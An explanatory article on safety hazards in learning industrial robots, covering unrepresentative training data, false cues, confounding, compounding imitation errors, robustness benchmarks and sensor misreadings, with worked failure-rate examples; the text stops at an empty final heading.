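# Biased training data and misread surroundings as safety hazards in learning industrial robots

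## What a learning industrial robot is and how its safety is normally assured

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a workplace closed to the public. For most of the technology's history, engineers programmed every movement and reaction in advance. In a learning industrial robot, some of the software, called the learned component, was instead trained on data such as labelled images, human demonstrations or trial runs in simulation. The rest of the robot is usually conventional, with the same motors, brakes and controllers as before.

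A learning industrial robot can injure someone even when nothing in it has broken. Its training data may have contained a different mix of situations than the workplace does, so that the learned component performs badly on something workers there do every day. Engineers call such data biased in a statistical sense, which doesn't imply prejudice. The robot may also misinterpret its sensor data and mistake a person for an object or empty floor. Poor training data often causes such misreadings, but glare or a badly placed pallet can cause them too. The methods engineers have used for decades to make machines safe are hard to apply to either problem.

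### Kinds of robot, and where the learning sits

The classic arrangement puts the arm behind a fence and stops it when someone opens the gate. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an arm intended for a space it shares with people. Mobile robots move about the floor: an automated guided vehicle carries goods, and a mobile manipulator is a cobot on a driving base. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), a survey of 203 European robot users, integrators and manufacturers, also covers humanoids, which copy the human form so that they can work in places laid out for people. Of those who answered, 71% put stationary cobots into every project, several projects or at least a pilot. (The question asked how likely their plant was to invest within two years, so some of these cobots may have existed only as plans.)

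*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) uses a four-level scale for how closely people and robots share a space: a fenced robot, separate work areas without a fence, a common area that human and robot use in turn, and a common area that both use at once. Gleirscher and colleagues found that, in practice, most collaborative robots (cobots) still took turns with people. The level depends on the whole installation, so ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for the robot itself, avoids the term "collaborative robot" and uses "collaborative" only for applications. For example, the same arm is more dangerous when it holds a blade than when it hands over foam blocks. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the tool or the load is often a greater threat than the robot.

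Learning can enter such a machine at four places. The most delicate is detecting people for a safety function, where a trained detector searches camera images of the floor and the robot stops when it finds a person. If the detector misses someone, the protection fails. Learning can also help the robot recognize workpieces, as when an arm picks mixed parts out of a bin. A mistake there usually leads to a dropped part or a jammed line, though a heavy part that slips out of a fast gripper can hit someone.

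Learned software can also choose the robot's motions. A trained model computes each movement from camera images, so the engineer no longer writes a path and nobody reviews the movement beforehand. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways people can teach a robot. In imitation learning, the robot learns a task from demonstrations, such as video recordings or movements that a person guides by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the robot's attempts, and training shifts its behaviour towards the attempts they preferred.

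The fourth place for learning is the robot's ordinary use, because this kind of feedback can continue after the robot starts work. Whoever approved the robot may then be responsible for a somewhat different machine a few months later. For now, this happens mostly in laboratories. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 20 that measured effects on both the robot and real human participants. Only three of the 20 dealt with industrial work, and half had fewer than 25 participants.

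### Learned control on a car production line

Learned motion control has reached real factories, but only on trial. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. In a proof of concept, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 used it on Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Another model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

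Success rates like this one apply to a particular task and hand. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version of the model succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in, with the same robot and hands. Success also depends heavily on training for the specific job. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training markedly improved performance, and that it dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

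The 96% success rate is close to useless as evidence about safety, because it only measures how often the bracket ends up in the right container. An attempt in which the arm swings past a technician's head before delivering the bracket counts as a success, while a harmless attempt that leaves the bracket in the bin counts as a failure.

The 96% figure is also a success rate per attempt, whereas safety engineers count dangerous failures per hour. If the robot made one attempt a minute, for example, a 4% failure rate would mean 2.4 failed attempts an hour. Robot safety functions have traditionally had to stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours. If every failed attempt could hurt someone, the robot would exceed that limit by a factor of more than two million. If the failed attempts are harmless, something other than the model's skill with brackets must make them so, and the 96% figure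 does not measure it.

The sample size is also unknown because, as 宋 points out, Google DeepMind published neither the number of trials nor the duration of the task. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 2,400 in 2,500. With only 25 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 80%.

### The example cell

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a relatively simple installation that they built at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. A fixed robot arm stands in the middle of a laboratory that simulates a production hall. Three ceiling cameras film the arm's surroundings from different angles and record both colour and depth. If a machine or another worker hides someone from one camera, the other two may still have a clear view. Trained workers walk about freely and may carry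 objects such as tool boxes, while automated guided vehicles carry goods across the same floor.

The arm has to stop for a person but does not have to stop for a vehicle, so a learned detector has to tell workers and vehicles apart. Kurzidem and colleagues do not treat a collision between the arm and a vehicle as a safety hazard, and they assume that each vehicle has its own conventional means of stopping for people.

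Conventional sensors are bad at telling people from vehicles. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, detects only that something has broken a beam, and a laser scanner detects only that something is at a certain distance. With either, the arm would halt for every passing vehicle. Plants avoid this at fixed crossing points by briefly suspending the curtain while a vehicle of known shape goes through, but this does not help where vehicles may cross anywhere. In the survey by Fraunhofer IPA, 22% of the experts who answered in their own words asked for AI-enabled sensors that can distinguish people from objects.

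The detector provides an economic benefit only when it classifies something as a vehicle and the arm keeps moving. This is also when it can cause an injury, because the arm does not stop for a worker misclassified as a vehicle.

### Hazard, risk and the order of measures

In machine safety, a hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a moving arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Gleirscher and colleagues repeat a 1986 division of robot hazards into impacts, in which the arm, its tool or a workpiece strikes someone, and trapping accidents, in which the arm pins someone against a wall or another machine. A hazard injures someone only in combination with other conditions, for example when the arm and a worker are moving toward the same spot. A protective measure works by ending that combination before anyone is hurt.

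The safety work on the example cell starts with the international standard ISO 12100, which puts protective measures in a fixed order. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, with a lighter arm, less force, a lower speed, or a layout with no gaps where someone could get stuck. The designer then adds guards and protective devices against the remaining risk, such as a fence, an interlocked gate, a light curtain, or a sensor that triggers a stop. Warnings, signs and instructions come last and may address only the risk that still remains.

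The measures come in this order because each later one depends on more things going right. A gap too wide to trap anyone stays wide on every shift, with or without power. A light curtain protects people only as long as its electronics work, and a sign protects only people who read it, remember it and are not in a hurry. The learned detector in the example cell is a protective device, so its designer should first have asked whether a slower or weaker arm would make it unnecessary. Often it would, but the plant does not want to accept the lower output.

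### Safety functions and performance levels

Some protective measures, such as fences, need no control equipment. Others rely on a sensor, a controller that evaluates its signal, and drives or brakes that respond. Together, these components perform a safety function, which is a function of the machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Examples include the emergency stop, speed monitoring and the monitored standstill, in which the controller continuously checks that the arm is not moving.

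ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not act when someone needs it. A light curtain that stops the arm for no reason interrupts production but hurts nobody, so that is not a dangerous failure.

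| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The last column assumes that the machine runs day and night. The longer periods make sense only across many machines, so a thousand years for one robot means roughly one failure a year among a thousand robots. The traditional limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours is the upper bound on the failure rate for PL d. Kurzidem and colleagues set PL b for their learned detector, a considerably less strict target.

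Engineers normally calculate these numbers. For example, if the components of a single-channel stop circuit have a combined mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, the failure rate is 1 ÷ (100 years × 8,760 hours per year), or about 1.1 in a million per hour, which falls in PL c. Adding a second channel that can stop the arm on its own lowers the rate, because both channels must then fail before anyone is in danger. Automatic self-tests lower it further by detecting a failed channel while the other still works.

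### Faults and functional insufficiencies

These calculations all rely on the assumption that parts work until they break. For example, a relay contact may weld shut or a cable may snap, and the part then no longer does what its data sheet specifies. These faults occur at random, at rates that a manufacturer can measure on large numbers of identical parts.

Software does not wear out as hardware does, so safety engineers treat it differently. They specify what the program must do in each situation, and reviewers and testers check the code against that specification. They accept the program if the specification is correct and the code matches it. This method is laborious, but it works fairly well for programs with simple rules, such as stopping the arm whenever input 4 goes low.

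Neither method covers a learned person detector, because nobody can write its specification in the usual form. Kurzidem and colleagues observe that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible, such as for what defines a human. In their account, the training data take the place of the specification. They add that the machinery standards hold learned software to the same requirements as any other software but give little guidance on how to meet them.

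A reviewer can therefore confirm that the cameras deliver sharp images, the computer never skips a cycle and the program runs the trained network correctly, and still not know whether the arm will stop for a worker whose upper body is behind a large box. If few of the training images showed people with boxes, the detector may well miss the worker even though nothing has malfunctioned. This is a realistic risk, since the detector in the example cell missed about a quarter of the people in a deliberately difficult set of test images.

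Such a weakness is a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in how the function was designed or trained that can cause harm even though no part has failed. The concept comes from car safety, where engineers call the situation that turns the shortcoming into dangerous behaviour a triggering condition. In the example cell, the insufficiency is the detector's poor performance on half-hidden bodies, and the triggering condition is the worker with the box.

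The same kind of insufficiency can occur without machine learning. If someone mounts a light curtain too close to an arm that takes long to stop, the system is unsafe even though every component works correctly. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise mention cobots that end up in an unsafe state even though their functions do not fail and meet all their requirements. The flaw is harder to find in a trained network. Anyone can detect the badly placed curtain with a tape measure and a formula for the stopping distance, but a network consists of a very large quantity of fitted numbers, none of which is labelled with what it represents.

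The two kinds of trouble also follow different patterns in time. A fault strikes one machine at one moment. An insufficiency is present in every copy of the software from the first day, and the same situation tends to bring it out again and again. Two identical detectors side by side will mostly miss the same worker, so the duplication that does so much for relays does little here, and a self-test finds nothing because there is nothing broken to find. (Learned components make random errors as well. Image noise can spoil the detection in one frame and leave the next one alone, and against errors of that sort repetition does help.)

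The hourly rate also means something different for an insufficiency. While a relay's rate is mainly a property of the relay, the rate for an insufficiency depends just as much on what happens around the robot. If somebody carries a large box past the arm once a year, the detector's weakness may hardly matter. If the plant changes its packaging and workers start doing this forty times a shift, the robot becomes dangerous, even though its software and test results are the same.

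## How unrepresentative training data leads to unsafe behaviour

Training a learned component means adjusting its internal numbers until its average error on the training examples is small. The procedure has no access to the plant, so it cannot weight situations by how often they occur there or how badly a mistake would hurt someone. It also picks up any regularity that lowers the error, even one unrelated to people and machines.

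### Situations that are missing or rare

Suppose 1 in 100 people in the training images for the example cell is crouching. If the detector missed all of them, its missed-detection rate on those images would rise by only about one percentage point, so training does little to correct these misses. Kurzidem and colleagues note that most image collections for person detection show people walking or standing upright.

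Test images usually come from the same collection, which hides the weakness. Say the detector misses 40% of crouching people and 1% of upright people. With 1% of people crouching, the overall missed-detection rate is

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.4%.

The plant then installs the detector in a maintenance cell, where people kneel to reach bolts and cables and 30% of them are crouching at any moment. The rate becomes

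0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 1% = 12.7%.

The same software now misses nine times as large a share of the people in front of it. These percentages are invented, but the effect occurs in any workplace where a subgroup that the detector handles badly is common.

Developers who rely on the overall figure can also choose the wrong improvement. On the original test images, halving the misses among crouching people lowers the rate from 1.4% to 1.2%, while halving the misses among upright people lowers it to 0.9%. A team that wants a better score will therefore work on detecting upright people. In the maintenance cell, that would lower the rate only from 12.7% to 12.4%, while halving the misses among crouching people would lower it to 6.7%.

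Even the 40% figure is imprecise if it comes from a small sample. A test set of 1,000 people would contain about ten who crouch, and four misses in ten are compatible with a true miss rate from about 12% to 74%. For a situation missing from the test set, such as a worker in a fire protection suit, the test gives no estimate.

### False cues

A detector can also fail in situations that the training data seems to cover well, because it has learned to rely on the wrong feature. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that if all the good examples were recorded in bright daylight and all the bad ones at night, the detector may learn to tell day from night instead of good from bad.

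This could happen by accident in the example cell. The team films workers during the day shift and films the vehicles at night, when the hall is empty and nobody gets in the way. In these images, brightness separates people from vehicles perfectly and is much easier to compute than the outline of a body, so the detector may well learn to rely on it. If it does, when a worker walks up to the arm on the late shift, the detector reports a vehicle and the arm keeps moving.

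The team could still have this problem even if it had filmed workers in every posture. A test with images from the same sessions would not reveal it, because light and label are correlated in those images too. Nobody could calculate the missed-detection rate for the late shift by changing the proportions, as in the crouching example, because the recordings contain no people in the dark.

The Dutch research institute TNO interviewed twelve experts for the country's labour ministry. In its report, *Essential H&S Requirements for Industrial Machines Equipped with Machine Learning* (Steijn, Janssens and colleagues, 2018), one of them describes a Chinese study in which a system had to tell criminals from innocent people by their photographs. By the expert's account, some of the pictures came from LinkedIn profiles and others showed detainees. People smile on LinkedIn and mostly don't in custody,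 so a system could score well by detecting smiles.

### When safe practice hides the danger

TNO's report also describes a hypothetical welding robot that starts to weld before the people around it have put on protective goggles. The robot has learned that welding is low-risk because its records contain no injuries. There were no injuries because everyone nearby had always worn goggles while it welded.

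Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor influences two variables and distorts the apparent link between them. Here the third factor is the goggles. Welding began only once people had put them on, and the goggles blocked the light that would have damaged their eyes. The records therefore show how often welding injures nearby people who are wearing goggles, but the robot treats this as the risk of welding in general.

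More data of the same kind would not reveal the risk of welding without goggles. After 10,000 welds with goggles and no eye injuries, one can be 95% confident that the injury rate with goggles is below about 3 in 10,000. A million more such welds would lower that limit, but the injury rate without goggles could still be anything from zero to 100%, because the data would still include no welds without them.

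Recording whether people wore goggles would not be enough either, because the entry would always be "yes" and the robot cannot learn anything from an entry that never varies. Collecting the missing data would mean welding next to unprotected people, so the knowledge has to come from a person who knows that a welding arc can injure the eye.

Good safety discipline makes a plant's records more misleading as training data. The robot would have learned the danger more accurately from the records of a careless plant that had a few eye injuries.

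TNO modelled the welding case on a medical one. An expert described a Microsoft research project to help doctors sort patients into high and low risk. The system rated patients with chest pains and symptoms of asthma as low-risk. Steijn and colleagues explain that it did so because hospitals tended to admit these patients early, and few of them died.

The causal order is slightly different in the medical case. Goggles go on before the welding, whereas early admission is a consequence of the symptoms, so early care is strictly a mediator (a step between cause and outcome) rather than a confounder. The mistake is still much the same, because both systems attribute the effect of a protective measure to the danger itself. The medical prediction was correct while hospitals kept admitting such patients early, but it would have become wrong once doctors used it to send them home. Similarly, the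 robot's estimate becomes wrong once the robot stops waiting for the goggles.

The welding case is invented, and it requires a robot that can decide when to start, which few engineers would allow. A milder version could occur with less freedom, if software tuned the arm's speed using a log of how close people came to it. Workers who know the arm keep well back when it swings fast, so the log would show the fewest close approaches at the highest speeds. Software that relied only on the log would then speed the arm up, even when a new employee who hasn't learned to keep back is nearby.

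### Wrong and inconsistent labels

The detector in the example cell learns to recognise people from images on which annotators have drawn and labelled boxes. A worker may lean over a vehicle to straighten its load, and an annotator may draw one box around both and label it "vehicle". If most annotators do this, the detector learns to report a vehicle when someone is bending down within reach of the arm.

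Inconsistent labels also cause harm. For example, one annotator might label a worker when only an arm is visible, while another leaves such workers unlabelled. The detector is then trained on conflicting labels for nearly identical images and learns to detect these workers with only middling confidence, which may be too low to trigger a stop.

Random labelling errors matter less than a habit the annotators share. If 2% of the labels are wrong in no particular pattern, the other 98% mostly outweigh them. Errors from a shared habit are not offset in this way, and they usually affect the test images too, because the same people label those. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 labelled people and the detector misses 250 of them, or 25%. If the annotators overlooked another 50 half-hidden workers whom the detector also missed, the true miss rate is 300 out of 1,050, or 29%, but the measured rate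 would still be 25%.

### Further learning from a narrow stretch of work

Labels can also come from the people who work with the robot. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that sorts objects from a conveyor belt into buckets. An operator teaches the arm by demonstration and corrects it with gestures. The paper's risk model treats this on-the-job training as a hazardous situation in itself, because it can leave the robot with a badly trained component. The arm illustrates the method, and the paper reports no measurements from it.

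A robot that keeps learning at work learns from whatever is happening around it. Suppose the detector in the example cell keeps learning through a summer shutdown. Normally, half of the moving shapes it sees are workers, but during the shutdown only 1 in 50 is. If a stooping worker and a loaded vehicle are equally likely to produce a certain blurred outline, the correct probability that the outline is a worker is 50% with the normal mix but 2% with the shutdown mix. An arm that stops whenever this probability exceeds 10% would have stopped for the outline in June but will not stop for it in September, when everyone is back.

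The detector may also lose skills it doesn't use for a while. Learning from new examples changes the same internal numbers that encode the old skills. If no crouching worker appears for weeks, nothing in the new data preserves the detector's response to crouching workers. Researchers call the extreme form of this loss catastrophic forgetting.

A safety assessment made before a robot learns new tasks may no longer apply afterwards. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) points out that the guidance then being drafted for collaborative robots required the hardware, software and task to be in their final form when experts assessed them. A robot that people teach new tasks on the shop floor does not meet that requirement.

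Assessing the demonstration cannot replace assessing the learned task, because the robot may not move as its teacher did and its movement may be unsafe even if the demonstration met every safety requirement. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because it was built differently and gripped the pendulum in another way.

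### Demonstrations that never show a recovery

The simplest way to copy a demonstration is to treat each moment as a separate training example. The camera image and joint positions are the input, and the person's next movement is the correct output. Training produces a policy, a learned rule for turning what the robot senses into its next movement.

Suppose a worker trains a robot arm to place a metal part in a fixture by guiding it through the task fifty times. The worker is skilled and deletes the runs that go wrong, so the part sits straight in the gripper in every remaining run. Then, in production, the arm grips a part slightly crooked. The camera image no longer matches anything in the demonstrations, so the arm's next movement is a little worse, which takes it even further from what it was shown. A few seconds later, it may be forcing the part against the edge of the fixture or swinging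 through a space it has never entered before, where a worker has learned to feel safe.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how badly a learned copy of a demonstrator can perform. Suppose a task has T steps, and the copy chooses a wrong movement with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator visited. Each wrong movement carries a penalty of at most 1. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the copy would make Tε wrong movements on average.

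After a first mistake, however, the copy may be in a situation that the demonstrator never visited, where ε says nothing about its behaviour. In the worst case, every remaining step is bad as well. A first mistake at step t then costs up to T − t + 1, and its probability is at most ε. Adding this up over all steps gives

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than εT². The extra cost can thus grow with the square of the task length. (It can't exceed T, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes explicit, because there are only T steps to get wrong.)

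With one mistake in 10,000 steps, for example, the bound is one bad step for a task of 100 steps and 100 bad steps for a task of 1,000 steps. Without compounding, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1 bad steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that errors do build up this fast in some problems. But if the demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps, and the copy has learned to respond correctly in the situations its own mistakes lead to, total error grows only in proportion to T. To train such a copy, Ross and colleagues let it act, recorded the situations it reached, and added the expert's answers for those situations to the training data. They used this method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. On a factory floor, it means letting a partly trained robot make mistakes while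 an expert supervises it.

Copying errors may grow faster in robot arms than in video games. The square law treats each move as either right or wrong, which makes sense for a game with a few buttons, but a copied joint angle is almost never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous commands the error can grow exponentially with task length, and that longer demonstrations do not remove the problem. These worst-case results don't predict that a particular arm will fail, but they mean that a low error on the demonstrations guarantees very little about how the arm will perform on a long task.

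Existing robot data resemble the fifty clean runs. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, finds that most data sets lean strongly towards successful expert demonstrations and that researchers often discard failed attempts. According to *RaC* (2025), adding more expert runs is a poor remedy because experts rarely get into the situations the robot needs to learn about.

The evidence on how much recovery data help is mixed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in simulated homes, in which a single failed grasp ended many runs. Adding examples of recoveries raised the success rate at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. But the main policy closed most of this gap without such examples as it trained for longer.

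Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, which builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects such as bowls and soup cans. They collected 2,178 failures that six robot models had produced on their own, such as a missed grasp or a bowl knocked out of place, and had models continue from there. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, completed 94.5% to 98.4% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the group of tasks, but only 16% to 33% from the failed states. Adding human demonstrations of recoveries to its training raised this only to 18% to 33%.

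Some drop was inevitable, because a model had already failed from each of these starting points. Liu and colleagues also observed that models tended to repeat the failed action, often with progressively worse results. This is more worrying for safety than the drop itself, because an arm that keeps pushing at a jammed part is much more dangerous than one that stops.

### Learned motion under changed conditions

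Standard demonstrations leave out changes to the workplace as well as recovery, and the effects of workplace changes have been measured in more detail. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO's tasks while changing one factor at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the arrangement of objects. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants. Under its standard rules, as *DIVA* (2026) describes them, a model trains only on the unchanged demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

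Models have since improved, though unevenly. The table combines two models from the original study with two from October 2026, reported in *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | Source | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Different starting pose | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
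| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 80.0% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 87.8% |

The standard scores are nearly the same, and they barely predict the scores in the other columns. ΔWAM performs almost as well when the arm starts in a different pose, but it fails about four times in ten when the camera has moved. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports 94.5% under camera changes for a model from November, with smaller gains for changes to the robot or the layout. A model from June, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), still scored only 9.8% with a moved camera. Some of the camera changes are drastic, such as doubling the distance to the scene, but others turn the camera by as little as 2 degrees, which someone could do by accident.

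More varied training data help a robot handle changed conditions when the data cover those conditions well. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional, varied runs. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

They also found that models relied on false cues. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target had moved, which suggests that they had learned where the object usually was. When the instruction named tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the soup. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) describes models that made the usual grasping motion even after the object had been removed. It treats these observations as a reason for further tests, not as proof of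 memorization.

This is probably the benchmarks' most important finding for safety. An arm that reaches for the place where the part always lay in training will also reach there when a worker's hand is in the part's place.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies under 42 kinds of change. Of the changes, 22 were in place before the run and 20 occurred during it, such as an object moving or a camera dropping out. Success rates on the unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Changes during the run lowered success rates by 26.5 percentage points on average. Pausing after the disturbance raised them by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested this way, but lowered them by 16 points for the fifth.

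Combining changes produced the most striking result. One policy succeeded 87.5% of the time under one change and 99.2% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 87% of the time with both at once. It succeeded only 12.9% of the time, compared with 9.2% to 12.5% for the other four policies.

This result needs some caution because the test used eight tasks and all five policies succeeded about one time in eight, even though their performance differs a lot elsewhere. Perhaps the combination made seven of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy, in which case the result would reflect the test more than the robots. Fei and colleagues provide better evidence for the general point. They ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes with OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found that two changes together hurt performance more than their separate effects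 would predict. Moving a plant to a new hall makes several such changes at once, to the light, the camera angles and the layout.

These figures all come from simulators and count failed tasks, many of which would be harmless. Tests on physical robots have had similar results but are less detailed. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a policy trained only on real demonstrations got much worse at picking and placing in a laboratory when given new kinds of objects or unfamiliar starting poses. Adding simulated variation to its training made the decline smaller.

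The slight drop reported from the Mercedes-Benz trial sounds better, and the trial was closer to ordinary factory work. But the humanoid had trained for that job, and Apptronik's chief executive did not say how large the drop was or what was different on the real line.

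## How a robot misreads what its sensors report

Before the arm stops for an approaching worker, a sensor records the scene and a network labels what is in the recording. Other software works out the person's position and speed, and in some robots it also predicts what they will do next. The controller then compares the distance between the person and the robot with the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the moving robot can still stop before contact.

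Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, point out that an error in the visual component can pass through the controller and leave too small a gap between person and robot. The controller cannot correct the error because it is calculating correctly from a wrong input.

### The sensor signal

Some errors enter the sensor data before software processes it. If sunlight shines directly into a camera, the pixels it hits reach their maximum value, and a worker in that part of the image may not appear in the data. Dust on the lens blurs the image. Dust or welding smoke in the air scatters a laser scanner's light back to it, so the scanner may report a solid surface where none exists.

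Shiny and transparent surfaces mainly interfere with distance measurements. A stereo camera finds the distance to a point by matching it in two images taken from slightly different positions. On polished metal, the two lenses may pick up reflections of different things, and through a glass door, they record whatever is behind it. A laser scanner times how long a pulse takes to return, but a mirror-like surface can send the pulse in another direction.

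The most common problem is probably a blocked view. Munasinghe, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2022), in *COVERED, CollabOratiVE Robot Environment Dataset for 3D Semantic segmentation*, recorded a cell of 24 square metres in which two cobots, an automated vehicle and an operator kept blocking the view of one another. The researchers needed four laser scanners to avoid losing sight of objects completely.

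### The label

A typical detector proposes rectangles in the image and scores each one for "person" and "vehicle". Software then discards every rectangle whose scores are both below a threshold. The detector can therefore miss a worker in two ways, and the arm keeps moving in both. Either "vehicle" gets the higher score, or neither score reaches the threshold and the worker is treated as background. The second also happens when a worker is mistaken for a box, because the example cell only has labels for people and vehicles.

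As with the crouching workers, a good overall score can hide errors about people. Munasinghe and colleagues trained two networks, RandLA-Net and KPConv, to label each point in their laser data. RandLA-Net correctly labelled 96% of all points and 98% of those on the vehicle, but only 87% of those on people. The floor and walls had about eight times as many points as the people, so they dominated the average. KPConv, trained on the same data, correctly labelled 99% of the points on people.

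Many of the errors on 13% of a person's points may lie along the edges of the body, so the figure doesn't mean that the robot misses 13% of people. Edges still matter near a robot, and Munasinghe and colleagues noticed that KPConv drew better boundaries when people and objects were close together.

### Position, speed and the next movement

A robot can label a worker correctly and still put them in the wrong place on its map. If someone knocks a camera 2 degrees out of alignment, a person 4 metres away appears about 14 centimetres from their true position. The error is the same in every image, so the reported positions look steady and plausible.

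Steady errors can be more dangerous than random ones. Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, simulated an arm that drilled and welded near a pair of hands. They falsified the signal from one joint sensor at a time, which gave the arm a wrong reading of its own position, not the person's. When they added a constant offset, the tool came within 20 centimetres of a hand in about 1% of the recorded samples. Under random noise, the robot lost time and skipped some steps, but the tool never came that close, mostly because the planning software could not compute a path until the noise stopped.

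Speed is harder to estimate than position, because the software calculates it from the difference between positions. Suppose each position may be off by 5 centimetres and the camera takes 25 images a second. The errors in two consecutive images can add up to 10 centimetres over 0.04 seconds, so the estimated speed can be wrong by 2.5 metres per second, which is faster than walking. Averaging over more images reduces this error, but the estimate then lags when somebody suddenly speeds up.

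Some systems also predict where a person's body will be a moment later. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) predicted the positions of 13 body joints. Given exact starting positions, their network was off by an average of 22 millimetres at 80 milliseconds ahead and 69 millimetres at 400 milliseconds. Assuming that the person would stay still gave errors of 24 and 88 millimetres, so over the shortest interval the network was only 2 millimetres more accurate.

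In *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined gaze, posture, object positions and a motion sensor on the hand to guess which part a worker wanted. They tested the system on a person who was not in the training data. It was right only 35% of the time early in the movement, when a guess would be most useful, and 89% of the time when it had the most movement data.

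The same system's accuracy fell from 88% to 77% when something hid the worker's face, to 43% with the upper body hidden and to 30% with the whole body hidden. Low light reduced it only to 84%, but the experimenters simulated this by darkening normal images, and a real camera in a dark hall would also add noise. A wrong prediction usually makes the robot fetch the wrong part. It becomes dangerous if the robot moves into a space because it predicted the worker's hand would go elsewhere.

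### Delay

The robot reacts to information that is already old, because each prediction takes time to compute. Thumm and colleagues' system took 66 milliseconds to compute a typical prediction on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. More than two thirds of that time went into checking whether the input was unfamiliar.

The specification for the example cell uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, at which a person covers about 11 centimetres in 66 milliseconds. At 25 images a second, up to 40 milliseconds may pass before the camera takes its next image. If the software stops the arm only after five images in a row give the same result, that adds another 160 milliseconds. The worker may then have come 43 centimetres closer before the brakes begin to act, and the arm may have been moving towards the worker as well.

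An engineer can allow for a constant delay by adding the distance covered during it to the safety margin. A varying delay is harder to allow for. The 66 milliseconds are a median, so half of the predictions took longer. Thumm and colleagues list guaranteed computing times as future work.

Changes that seem unrelated to the camera can also use up the margin. Adigun and colleagues simulated an arm working with a person at a conveyor belt, and used search software to vary the conditions until the two came too close. One violation appeared when the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. Plant staff could easily make that change without thinking of the vision system.

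### Three groups of missed workers

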